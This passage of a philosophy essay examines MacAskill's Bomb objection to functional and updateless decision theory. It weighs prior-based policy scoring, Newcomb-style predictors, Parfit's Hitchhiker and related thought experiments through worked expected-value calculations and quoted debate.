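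One commenter under MacAskill's essay suspects that the tiny probability misleads people for reasons unrelated to FDT. The commenter expects that most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of $10⁻²¹, while a person who sees the fine in Left and takes that box anyway is $900 worse off than if she had taken Right. She still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but her choice looks stubborn rather than insane. The fear of burning to death therefore accounts for some of the case's force, though even with a fine, the policy with the lower expected cost can require a choice that she can see will lose her money.

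### The bomb as evidence about her own choice

The person in the story has not yet chosen, but the bomb is already strong evidence of what she will choose. Let *r* be the probability, before she looks, that she is someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb. Suppose that the predictor forecasts exactly this response and is equally accurate about both kinds of people. A Right-taker then finds a bomb with probability 1 − ε, and a Left-taker finds one with probability ε. By Bayes' rule,

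P(Right | bomb) = (1 − ε)*r* / [(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*)]

Suppose she has studied FDT for years and gives herself only a one-in-a-billion chance of taking Right, so *r* = 10⁻⁹. After she sees the bomb, the odds in favour of Right are about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁴, or a quadrillion to one. She should conclude that she was wrong about herself and is about to pay the $100. Left would still be the likelier choice only if her initial *r* were below 10⁻²⁴, and no one knows their own character that well.

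Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without explaining why, that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does. If such an idealised agent is also certain that FDT recommends Left here, *r* is 0 and stays 0 whatever she sees, so she has to conclude that the predictor made a mistake. MacAskill's description of a follower of FDT who knowingly walks into the fire fits this agent. It fits a human admirer of the theory less well because, given the numbers in the case, she will almost certainly turn out not to follow it.

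Readers who picture the bomb and feel sure that they would take Right are imagining the ordinary outcome for people like them. The predictor correctly foresaw their choice, as she nearly always does, and put a bomb in Left, so they pay $100 and live. This doesn't refute MacAskill. He asks what a person ought to do on finding the bomb, and predicting what that person will do doesn't answer his question.

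### What does the simulated person see?

FDT's advice in the Bomb case depends on whether the simulated person sees a bomb in Left, which the description doesn't specify. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, raised this question in a comment under MacAskill's essay.

Suppose the simulated person sees an empty box. She takes Left, as almost anyone would, because it is free and harmless, so the predictor forecasts Left and puts no bomb there. If the real person then finds a bomb, she knows that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, and that her response to a bomb had no influence on the forecast, since nobody simulated that response. The best policy under the prior is therefore to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. Its expected cost is ε × $100, or $10⁻²², compared with ε × D for taking Left regardless. On this reading, followers of UDT take Right and MacAskill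 has no counterexample.

Now suppose that the simulated person does see a bomb. The real person then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) uses this to deny that a follower of FDT takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss and may take a box. The box holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. She can't follow the advice to leave the box if the coin landed tails, because she can't tell how it landed.

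If someone would take Left, her simulation always sees a bomb, but she herself sees one only if the predictor errs. So when she sees a bomb, she should think that she is almost certainly the simulation, and that taking Left saves the real person $100. If she cares about the real person as much as about herself, she is again comparing ε × D with $100, and Left is the better choice.

But she may not care what happens to her copies. Wei Dai considers someone so strictly selfish that even an exact copy of her counts as somebody else. If she is the simulation, she disappears as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. Right is therefore at least as good for her in both cases and far better in one, however unlikely it is that she is real. UDT cannot capture this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and has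 no way to mark one person in a history as "me". In effect, it requires her to be altruistic towards her copies. Wei Dai concludes that a version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have some selfish values of this kind. He sees less of a problem for AI systems, because nobody needs to build them with such values.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but said she might object that she had made no such commitment and had no reason to act as if she had. He did not know how to answer her without showing that her values were mistaken.

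The denial of "full knowledge" depends on the predictor using a simulation, and MacAskill could avoid it by changing a few words of the case. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* suggests a predictor who carefully analyses the person's brain instead. FDT would still recommend Left, because the forecast still depends on how the person reasons, but she would no longer have any particular reason to suspect that she is a simulation. One could insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but this is a large claim about minds, and FDT's argument for Left doesn't need it.

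### How could the predictor write the note?

The note causes a separate problem. The predictor could report her forecast only after making it, so it is unclear what note, if any, the simulated person read. If the simulation included no note, the predictor forecast the choice of someone who lacked information that the real person has. If it did include one, the predictor wrote it before running the simulation, when she didn't yet know whether there would be a bomb, so the note carries no information about the bomb. A commenter under MacAskill's essay complains that the set-up is circular, because the forecast depends on the note and the note depends on the forecast.

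The predictor can avoid the circularity by choosing the note first, then working out what the person would do on reading that Left contains a bomb. She plants the bomb and leaves the note if the person would take Right, and does neither if the person would take Left. The note is informative because it appears only with a bomb. But the predictor is forecasting a response to a situation she may never create, much as a ransomware gang might estimate whether a company would pay before deciding to attack it.

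Without some such arrangement, the stated error rate may be impossible. If someone always does the opposite of what the note forecasts, every honest note the predictor leaves will contain a wrong forecast. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* considers a predictor who leaves notes with a fixed probability, whatever she has forecast, and sometimes lies in them. The person can find no note, a note forecasting Left or a note forecasting Right, and can take either box in each case, so there are eight possible policies. To keep her error rate below 10⁻²⁴ even against a policy of defying every note, the predictor can hardly ever leave an honest one. If nearly all her notes are honest, she can leave a note only about once in 10²⁴ cases. The commenter calculates that the best policy is then to take Left if there is no note, and Right if there is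 a note forecasting Right.

So with this kind of predictor, FDT advises the person holding the note to pay the $100. MacAskill derived the opposite advice by comparing only two policies, one for each box, as though every possible agent had the same information. His critic has a fair point that adding a note changes the problem, but the critic's result depends on assumptions MacAskill never made, in particular that the predictor leaves notes without regard to her forecast.

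### The repaired case

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) rewrites the story to remove these ambiguities and calls the result Bomb\*. The boxes are transparent, so the person can see the bomb and needs no note. The predictor forecast which box the person would take on seeing a bomb in Left. The predictor then put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and kept Left empty if the forecast was Left. Forecasts about this situation are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The story doesn't mention a simulation, and it replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb in Right, which takes hours to clean up.

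The forecast has the same form as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It isn't circular, because it concerns a single situation that the predictor can describe in advance. The predictor can also forecast what someone who defies every forecast would do. She would take Left on seeing a bomb, so the predictor leaves Left empty. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* repairs the case differently, with a predictor who forecasts both what the person would do on learning that there is a bomb and what she would do on learning that there isn't.

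The sums for Bomb\* are almost the same as before. With the $100 fee put back in place of the glitter, and assuming that everyone takes Left when it is empty, the policies differ only in how the person responds to a bomb:

- Left even if there is a bomb: ε × D
- Right if there is a bomb: (1 − ε) × $100

The predictor occasionally makes a mistake about someone with the second policy and leaves Left empty, so she pays nothing. This lowers her expected cost by $10⁻²². The Left policy is still better for any D up to about $10²⁶, so followers of FDT and UDT take Left and die in the rare case where the bomb is there.

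In general, FDT recommends Left when the predictor forecasts the person's response to the bomb itself and errs rarely enough, whether the forecast comes from a simulation, a study of the brain or some other model of how the person reasons. FDT recommends Right if the forecast was about a different situation, such as an empty box. MacAskill's wording leaves it unclear which kind of case he has described, but Bomb\* is plainly the first kind, so FDT recommends Left there, which is the verdict he objected to. Defenders of FDT therefore can't answer the objection by finding faults in the original story.

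Supporters of FDT can't rely on the simulation either. In the discussion under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a reader suggests that the person should take Left because she is probably a hypothetical version of herself, whose choice spares the real one. The poster, who supports FDT, thinks this helps people see the appeal of Left. But supporters must still say what someone should do if she really is in front of the bomb, and why.

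### Two sums that both sides can accept

Both sides can accept the arithmetic in Bomb\*. Taking Left is the better policy by the prior, but once the person has seen the bomb, taking Right leaves her better off.

MacAskill can endorse both results because he judges acts separately from the dispositions behind them. On this view, which he calls Global CDT, he would presumably approve of a disposition to take Left in Bomb\*, at least for someone who could acquire it before the predictor made her forecast, but condemn the act of taking Left. "Commitment theory" involves a similar distinction. Decision theory would cover which act is rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

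Wei Dai objects to this division in a comment on the post that proposes it. He is unsure what "rational" means, but he doesn't want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational until someone has ruled out the simpler view that people should always do what is rational. His objection shows that people can accept both sums and still disagree. Even if Left is the better policy and Right is the better act, the person in front of the boxes can take only one box, and she wants to know which sum should decide her choice.

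Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the second sum should guide the choice, so a critic who uses the principle as a premise against FDT assumes the very point in dispute. Someone who dismisses the bomb because it is rare makes the opposite assumption, since it is rare only under the prior and the person choosing can already see it. MacAskill can appeal to how obvious his principle seems with a live bomb in view, while Demski, who defends taking Left, can appeal to the error rate that MacAskill wrote into the story. The case gives no rule for choosing between the two.

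## Should a theory be scored before or after the facts of the case are known?

In comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski proposes a rule for choosing between the two sums, which is also the most careful version of the rarity defence. Every decision problem comes with a prior, and Demski scores a theory by the expected utility of its recommended policy under that prior. In MacAskill's story, the death of a person who takes Left counts against FDT with a weight of one in a trillion trillion, and the $100 she saves in all the other cases counts in its favour.

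The rule also answers one of MacAskill's complaints. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT's followers achieve the most utility, but MacAskill finds that they mean different things by this. Sometimes they mean the utility an agent gets over her lifetime, sometimes the average she would get if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes the utility she can expect, without saying when she forms that expectation. Demski specifies that she forms it before observing anything in the problem. Demski also concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper should have included a simple setting in which the claim is precise.

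A defender who follows this rule can seem to be fighting the hypothetical, because MacAskill asks about someone who already sees the bomb and she answers about someone who doesn't. Demski accepts that UDT "changes the problem" in this sense, but thinks the story permits it, because the stated error rate implies that things could have gone otherwise. In a version without the predictor, a person has to choose between burning to death and paying $100. A follower of CDT or EDT sees no difference between this and Bomb, because the history of the boxes doesn't affect what she will get. A follower of FDT thinks the two problems are very different, and would pay the $100 in the version without the predictor.

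### Rare situations still count

Demski writes that FDT gives the situation with the bomb only "one-trillion-trillion-th consideration". This can sound like permission to give terrible advice wherever hardly anyone will need it, but scoring by the prior is stricter than that. The score of a policy π is a sum over the observations *o* that the agent might make:

EU(π) = Σ P₀(*o*, supposing π) × V(*o*, π)

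Here V(*o*, π) is what she can expect after observing *o* if she follows π. Suppose a machine plants the bomb at random, with probability 10⁻²⁴, regardless of what anyone would do about it. If D is again the dollar loss she considers as bad as burning to death, taking Left when she sees the bomb adds 10⁻²⁴ × D to the expected cost of her policy, and taking Right adds 10⁻²⁴ × $100. Both losses are multiplied by the same probability, so it cannot change which option is better. A follower of UDT who finds this bomb takes Right and pays the $100.

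In general, an agent can choose the best response to each observation separately, as long as her response to one affects neither how likely it is nor what happens to her if she observes something else. In MacAskill's story, her response does affect how likely the observation is. The bomb has probability ε if she would take Left and 1 − ε if she would take Right. So a small probability is not enough for the rarity defence, which works only where the advice that looks bad also keeps the situation rare, or at least brings some benefit outside it.

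MacAskill's sandwich example, in which someone expects to prefer avocado but turns out to prefer hummus, fails for this reason. Suppose she gave avocado a 70 per cent chance of being her favourite, and that her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other filling 6:

- always order avocado: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8
- always order hummus: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2
- order whichever she turns out to prefer: 10

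What she would order doesn't affect what she will turn out to like, so the policy in Demski's reply, ordering whichever she prefers, is best even when judged by the prior.

This reply shows that UDT's handling of the lunch example isn't absurd, but it gives no reason to prefer the prior as a standard, because scoring after the facts produces the same order. Examples where the two standards agree can't show which to follow when they differ, and Demski agrees that they differ in the bomb case.

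### A gambler and a lottery player

To make scoring by the prior attractive in the disputed case, Demski compares a follower of FDT who finds the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet. The odds were a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favour, but he now complains that the bet no longer looks rational. His complaint is silly, because the bet was a good one even though he lost.

But the gambler's money is already gone and he has nothing left to decide, while the person facing the bomb still has both boxes in front of her. If the gambler could take back his stake after seeing the dice, he would obviously do so, and nobody would tell him to leave it on the table because the odds had been good. The comparison shows that she needn't regret having had the policy of taking Left, but it doesn't show whether she should now carry it out.

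A defender can restore the comparison only by giving the gambler a choice after the dice have fallen and making the bet depend on how he would choose. A commenter under *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes such a bet. An agent and another person bet on a fair coin. The agent receives $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but the loser can call the bet a joke and walk away. The other person can predict whether the agent would pay after losing, and takes the bet seriously only if she would. An agent who would pay gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent who follows MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs would keep her dollar after losing, so she never gets a real bet and gains nothing.

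This is much closer to Bomb, and many people would pay the dollar. But some would pay because they had given their word or wanted to be trusted next time, and MacAskill removed such reasons from Bomb by making his agent the last person in the universe. To remove them here, suppose the other party has died since the toss, nobody will ever know whether the loser paid, and paying means burning a dollar bill. A reader who rejected Left will probably say that the loser should keep the dollar, so the repaired comparison repeats the original dispute with one dollar at stake.

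Another commenter under the same essay argues from a parody called "Lottery Decision Theory". A lottery ticket costs $100 and has one chance in a trillion trillion of winning $1 million. The commenter asks whether you should buy it, given that, though you don't know it, this is the one time you would win. This method can "prove" that people should play the lottery. The ticket is worth 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average, so the method must be faulty. The commenter thinks MacAskill uses the same method when he sets his story in the one case where the predictor was wrong.

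Other readers quickly traced the flaw to the word "unbeknownst". The lottery player doesn't know that her ticket will win, whereas the person in Bomb can see the bomb. A player who *did* know should certainly buy. Scoring by the prior gives the same answer, since a policy of buying a ticket only when one can see that it will win is better than never buying.

The lottery needs two changes before it resembles Bomb. The player must see the result before choosing, and people who would act on that result must lose money in the other outcomes. Suppose an organiser who forecasts perfectly charges $100 in advance to everyone who would pick up a winning $1 million ticket if they saw one on the counter. She then puts a ticket there for one person in a trillion trillion. The policy of picking it up loses almost exactly $100 on average, while the policy of leaving it loses nothing. Judged by the probabilities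 before the result is known, a player who sees the winning ticket should therefore leave it. The original parody embarrassed critics because everyone agrees that buying the ticket is foolish. With both changes, many people would pick up the ticket, and a critic can comfortably agree with them.

### Bad luck and bad advice

In reply to the lottery comment, Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who wrote *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, said that a decision theory has to give right answers in every situation, including those nobody will ever meet. Similarly, an ethical theory such as utilitarianism is false if it gives the wrong answer about what to do in a single case, however unusual. But a story in which being a utilitarian works out badly for someone is not a counterexample.

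This distinction seems right, and it limits the rarity defence. A player who turns down a lottery ticket that then wins has bad luck, but the advice she followed was still good. Someone who takes Left with the bomb in view already knows the outcome of each act, so if the advice is bad, luck doesn't excuse it. The defender has to argue that the advice is good even when the outcomes are known, and the small probability cannot show this without the further claim that the prior is the right standard.

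Critics can also do their own counting. Bentham's Bulldog points out that followers of CDT and EDT leave the situation with the bomb better off than followers of FDT, who burn. To compare this with Demski's count, imagine that 10²⁴ people with each policy enter MacAskill's story, and that the predictor forecasts how they would respond to a bomb:

| | Would take Left | Would take Right |
|---|---|---|
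| People who enter | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| People who find a bomb | about 1 | nearly all |
| Average loss among all who enter | 10⁻²⁴ × D | $100 |
| Average loss among those who find a bomb | D | $100 |

Demski relies on the third row and Bentham's Bulldog on the fourth. Both count correctly, but the table doesn't show which row measures rationality.

MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both conclude that "our theory gets the most utility" begs the question. Each theory does best by its own measure, since a causal decision theorist can say that her acts cause the most utility, and an evidential decision theorist can say that hers are the best news about utility. MacAskill adds that success in worlds the agent isn't in is a poor test, and that CDT and EDT could also pass it if their supporters could choose the worlds.

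Yudkowsky and Soares tried to resolve this by asking which theory a parent would want their daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the world is like. He would hope she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, CDT if he knew she didn't have it, and any theory but FDT if people burned FDT's followers at the stake. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives $1 million to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would take only one.

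These examples differ in strength. No advice about how to act can protect an agent from people who punish her for the theory she believes, so the stake example is little evidence about the theory's advice. The predictor who pays two-boxers does respond to what she would do. But a follower of UDT who thinks she is equally likely to meet this predictor and Newcomb's will include both in her prior. If both forecast perfectly, one-boxing brings her $1,000,000 from Newcomb's and nothing from the other, while two-boxing brings $1,000 and $1,000,000. So UDT, without any change to the theory, advises her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and she does as well as any policy allows. MacAskill is still right that which behaviour earns more depends on the world, but this is a stronger objection to the claim that one-boxing always wins than to Demski's rule.

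### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Long before FDT, decision theorists were arguing about whether rational agents should end up richer. *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation. Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that taking both would have made her $1,000 richer, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees, and asks, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Chloe thinks the comparison is unfair, because Erica had more money in front of her to begin with.

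Lewis defends Chloe's side in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose there was no million to be had, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts.

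He then concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. The question is whether the predictor could change sides, announce that he will leave a million only for people who are about to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT, and then do it.

- If taking one box were the irrational choice, one-boxers could expect the million and two-boxers could not. Taking one box would then be rational by EDT's standard.
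- If taking both were the irrational choice, two-boxers could expect the million, and taking both would be rational.
- If the two choices tied, neither would be irrational and he would never leave a million. Taking both would then be better by $1,000, so they wouldn't tie.

Each assumption contradicts itself, so the new problem is impossible. A two-boxer can expect people who are irrational by her standard to get rich, but a one-boxer would always be surprised if people who are irrational by hers did. Lewis therefore calls the argument a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently go on thinking that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing and one-boxers that they prove a great deal.

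Someone objected to Lewis that a sufficiently rational agent might be certain of taking both boxes. Her probability of taking one box would then be zero, the conditional expectation in the first case would be undefined, and the contradiction would disappear. Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating can't already be certain what she will do.

His argument seems to carry over to Demski's standard. If a predictor promised a million to people with whichever policy had the lower expected utility by the prior, the promise would make that policy the better one. This helps explain why defenders of UDT find the taunt so much more convincing than Lewis does. For them, a policy that can be expected from the prior to make people richer is rational by definition.

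In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) tries to state more exactly what the two sides are comparing by treating a decision problem as an experiment and asking what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and controls for everything the act cannot affect, she holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Taking both boxes then always brings $1,000 more, whether box B is opaque or transparent. If she varies the decision theory that people follow, the contents of the boxes change too, because the predictor responds to how people would choose. People with a one-boxing theory then tend to get a million dollars in both versions. Followers of EDT, who cite their greater wealth in the opaque version as an argument against two-boxing, end up poor in the transparent one.

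Greene favours the second experiment. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing whichever theory of rationality is correct, so Greene also rejects the idea that it rewards irrationality. A two-boxer should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer, and not explain this away by calling the reward a prize for being irrational.

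Luck matters in Bomb because the woman who takes Left and burns is about as unlucky as anyone could be, so she barely affects the result of an experiment that averages out luck. But bad luck put the bomb in the box, and MacAskill asks what she should do once it is there. Greene's second experiment compares whole theories very well, but a critic can accept its result and still deny that it answers MacAskill's question.

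### Would a causal decision theorist keep her theory?

Demski thinks one argument breaks the tie. Followers of CDT and EDT do best by their own standards at the moment of choice, but if they could choose how to decide in future problems, they would often choose, by those same standards, to decide as FDT recommends. A follower of FDT would not want to change.

Suppose a causal decision theorist will face Newcomb's problem next week, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time and has not yet looked at her. She is offered a pill that will make her take one box. Taking the pill will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so by CDT's own calculation, she can expect an average of $990,000 with the pill and $11,000 without it. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for it. Likewise, before the predictor in MacAskill's story has looked at her, she should pay almost $100 for a pill that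 would make her take Left even though she can see the bomb, as long as D is not astronomically large.

CDT's own measure now favours becoming a different kind of agent, so the result is more than each side winning by its own measure. If a theory implies that its followers should pay for protection from its later advice, its defenders need to explain why.

The argument doesn't hold if the predictor finished the forecast before offering the pill. Taking the pill can no longer put money in the box, so the causal decision theorist refuses it. If she could change herself however she liked, she would become someone who takes one box when the forecast comes after the change and both boxes when it came before. A follower of FDT takes one box in both cases, as long as the forecast depends on how she reasons. So a follower of CDT wouldn't choose to adopt FDT completely, and Demski claims only that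 she would prefer it in many of the problems under discussion.

A theory does not become right just because its followers would keep it. An agent whose only rule is never to change anything will always keep that rule. A follower of UDT with the bomb in front of her would also refuse a pill that made her take Right, if the predictor could foresee her accepting it, because accepting would affect the forecast in the same way as being a Right-taker. Demski can call this refusal consistent, but MacAskill would see it as repeating the mistake of taking Left.

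### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Even if everyone agrees that certain dispositions are worth acquiring, defenders of FDT still have to show that the acts those dispositions produce are rational. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues against this step with a story adapted from Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the consequences for himself, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, which everyone can also see, and the next day Tom leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and they both die.

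Chappell agrees that the pill was a good idea but thinks Joe's last decision was disastrously foolish. These judgements are compatible because a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to a particular act that is not worth doing.

The story has the same structure as Bomb, in that Joe's disposition protects him nearly all the time and kills him in a rare case where the other party makes a mistake. Chappell had opened with a different example, a demon who tortures people if they are too rational. A commenter replied that FDT and its relatives are meant for worlds that respond to what people would do, not to how they reason. That reply answers the demon example but not this story, because Tom cares only about whether Joe would give in.

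A defender can answer that Joe could not have had the protection without the act. Tom reads Joe's character, so if Joe were the kind of person who gives in when Tom slips up, Tom would see that threats can work on him. The disposition consists of ignoring threats when they come. Chappell makes a related mistake about a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer. He says she really wants to have the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor looks, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. That would get her $1,001,000, an outcome that an infallible predictor rules out.

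I don't think a critic has to dispute any of this.

Joe may be unable to give up any part of his decision procedure, and the procedure may be excellent, but the last act it makes him take may still be foolish. MacAskill makes the same distinction between procedures and acts in ethics. Someone who keeps her promises without calculating will usually do more good than someone who calculates every time, yet an act utilitarian can still say that keeping a few of those promises does more harm than good. Demski rejects this distinction, arguing that the best decision procedure follows the best policy and the best policy prescribes the best acts, so there is no further standard by which the act could fail.

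### A separate question for each side

MacAskill's own proposal, global expected utility theory, applies one standard to everything that can be evaluated. For any kind of thing, the right one is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT is the version that measures expected utility causally. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under Global CDT, betrayal is the right act, but the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what she is like and choose their partners accordingly. MacAskill doesn't call this rational irrationality, since no single thing is both rational and irrational.

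Demski's reply complicates this by pointing out that one can evaluate the output of a person's decision procedure when she sees a bomb in Left. If the predictor runs the same procedure, changing that output also changes the forecast, so Global CDT approves of the output "Left" but condemns the act of taking Left. Yet the act is just what happens when the procedure gives that output, and the person can't produce one without the other. MacAskill can insist that the output and the act are separate objects with separate evaluations, as he does for acts and characters, but it is harder to see how the person could use the two evaluations to decide.

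Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* leaves the word "rational" to the academic theories and gives FDT's insights another name. Schmied starts from blackmail by a near-perfect predictor, who threatens only people he predicts will pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing. Schmied suggests generalising this into a "great commitment" to always do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Commitment theory would then study what the great commitment covers.

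In Schmied's retelling of Bomb\*, the person who has made the great commitment sees the bomb, panics and reaches for Right, but can't bring herself to take it because that would betray her past self. In the end she takes Left and dies. Schmied hopes readers can at least imagine a real person making this choice, much as someone gets up early because she told herself to the night before, but doesn't ask them to call it rational. Whether anyone could keep a commitment when it means dying is, as Schmied says, an empirical question.

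Schmied claims that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT, but this holds only for people who made the great commitment before anyone predicted them. Someone who faces the bomb without having made it should take Left under FDT but Right under decision theory as Schmied's proposal leaves it, since she has no earlier commitment to honour. She could make the commitment on the spot, but by her own causal reasoning that would only kill her. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicted accurately enough to distinguish a person who would later make the commitment from one who already followed FDT, so people should make it soon and not worry about old forecasts. That is reasonable advice for readers, but it doesn't help the woman facing the bomb, whose predictor died long ago.

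Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as final either. The post says that the proposal ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. The post belongs to a series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which uses commitment theory only as a starting point and goes on to argue that the metaphysical claims FDT needs are true. If they are, taking Left needs no separate name, and the argument over which act is rational starts again.

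## What happens to the rarity defence when the costly situation is common?

In MacAskill's Bomb case, a follower of FDT has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning. Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which followers of FDT suffer for their policy nearly every time. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates a sleeper to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit, and it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If it predicts that she would, it wakes her, which is very good for her. Otherwise it lets her sleep on.

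Let W be the value of waking to her and L the cost of losing the leg. By the prior, the two policies are worth:

- cut: 0.999 × (W − L)
- refuse: 0.001 × W

Cutting is the better policy unless she values her leg (L) at more than about 99.9 per cent of the value of waking up (W). If waking is worth $1,000,000 to her and the leg $300,000, cutting is worth $699,300 and not cutting is worth $1,000. So under FDT she should cut.

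Of every 1,000 people who would cut, 999 wake up and lose a leg, while only one in 1,000 of those who would refuse wakes up, and she keeps both legs. In Bomb, people burn on FDT's advice only when the predictor makes a rare error, but in the leg case the predictor's errors benefit the people who ignore FDT's advice.

Defenders of FDT have complained to Bentham's Bulldog that it is unfair to describe the person in Bomb as burning "for no benefit", since people are better off on average for being disposed to take that box. They could say the same about the leg, because the disposition to cut got the sleeper woken. Bentham's Bulldog holds that by the time she picks up the knife, she is certain to be awake, so the cut adds nothing. Both points are true, since the first is about the policy and the second is about the act. But defenders can't say here, as they can in Bomb, that the bad outcome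 hardly ever happens. They have to say that thirty years of life were worth a leg, and that this is a reason to cut now.

Let *b* be the average gain from having a policy, *c* the loss it sometimes causes, and *p* the chance of that loss. The policy is worth having when *b* > *p* × *c*. In Bomb, the gain is about $100 and the loss is a horrible death, so the policy is worth having only if *p* is tiny. In the leg case, *p* is close to 1, but the gain is nearly the whole value of waking up and the loss is less severe than in Bomb, so the policy can be worth having even though the loss is common.

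### Parfit's Hitchhiker and the two full boxes

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a better-known case in which the costly situation is common. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000, which she must withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. According to both CDT and EDT, she shouldn't pay once she is safely in the city. If she follows either theory and knows she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave her in the desert.

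If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the policies are worth:

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- don't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the arithmetic supports this. Adding $1,001,000 to both results, for the life and the cash that the hitchhiker stands to lose, gives $990,010 and $11,000. These are the expected values of leaving the $1,000 and of taking both boxes when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The driver saves people who would give up $1,000 once they were in the city, just as the predictor fills box B for people who would give up $1,000 on seeing both boxes full.

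In both cases, someone with the better policy meets the costly situation 99 times in 100:

| | How often someone with the better policy pays for it | Price | What the policy has brought her by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 1 time in 10²⁴ | death by fire | nothing |
| Leg | 99.9% | a leg | thirty years awake |
| Hitchhiker | 99% | $1,000 | rescue from the desert |
| Transparent boxes | 99% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

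Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT makes better use of information. A follower of EDT facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, it turns the problem back into the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which she takes one box and can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. A follower of FDT would rather see the boxes' contents. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that she does slightly better with transparent boxes than with opaque ones. With these figures she gains $10 on average, because one time in a hundred she sees that B is empty and takes the $1,000. This counts strongly against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without a blindfold and so have no reason to pay for one.

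In the exchange that MIRI published, the correspondent raises the causal theorist's objection that FDT may be the best procedure to have beforehand, but someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares answers that he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes. He thinks people can act as they would have committed themselves to acting, much as they keep New Year's resolutions, though he allows that some may lack the willpower. The comparison with resolutions makes it believable that a person could leave the $1,000, but the correspondent is asking why she should when the million is already in the box.

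### Why do people pay the driver but take both boxes?

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people think it rational to pay the driver, while the most common view about the transparent boxes is that you should take both. They suspect a framing effect, in which the hitchhiker story draws attention to dying in the desert and the box story draws attention to the cash in the second box. Cheating the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions that shift so easily deserve little trust.

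The moral difference may be more than framing, however. If the hitchhiker would be so ashamed of cheating her rescuer that she would rather lose the $1,000, then paying has better consequences for her and CDT recommends it too. More generally, Schwarz proposes to build an agent who does well in a world like ours by taking a follower of CDT and making her care about what happens to others. She would still take both transparent boxes, but he adds that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. This is a rarity defence of CDT, but he offers it as a point about which agents would prosper, not as a reason to think that taking both boxes is right.

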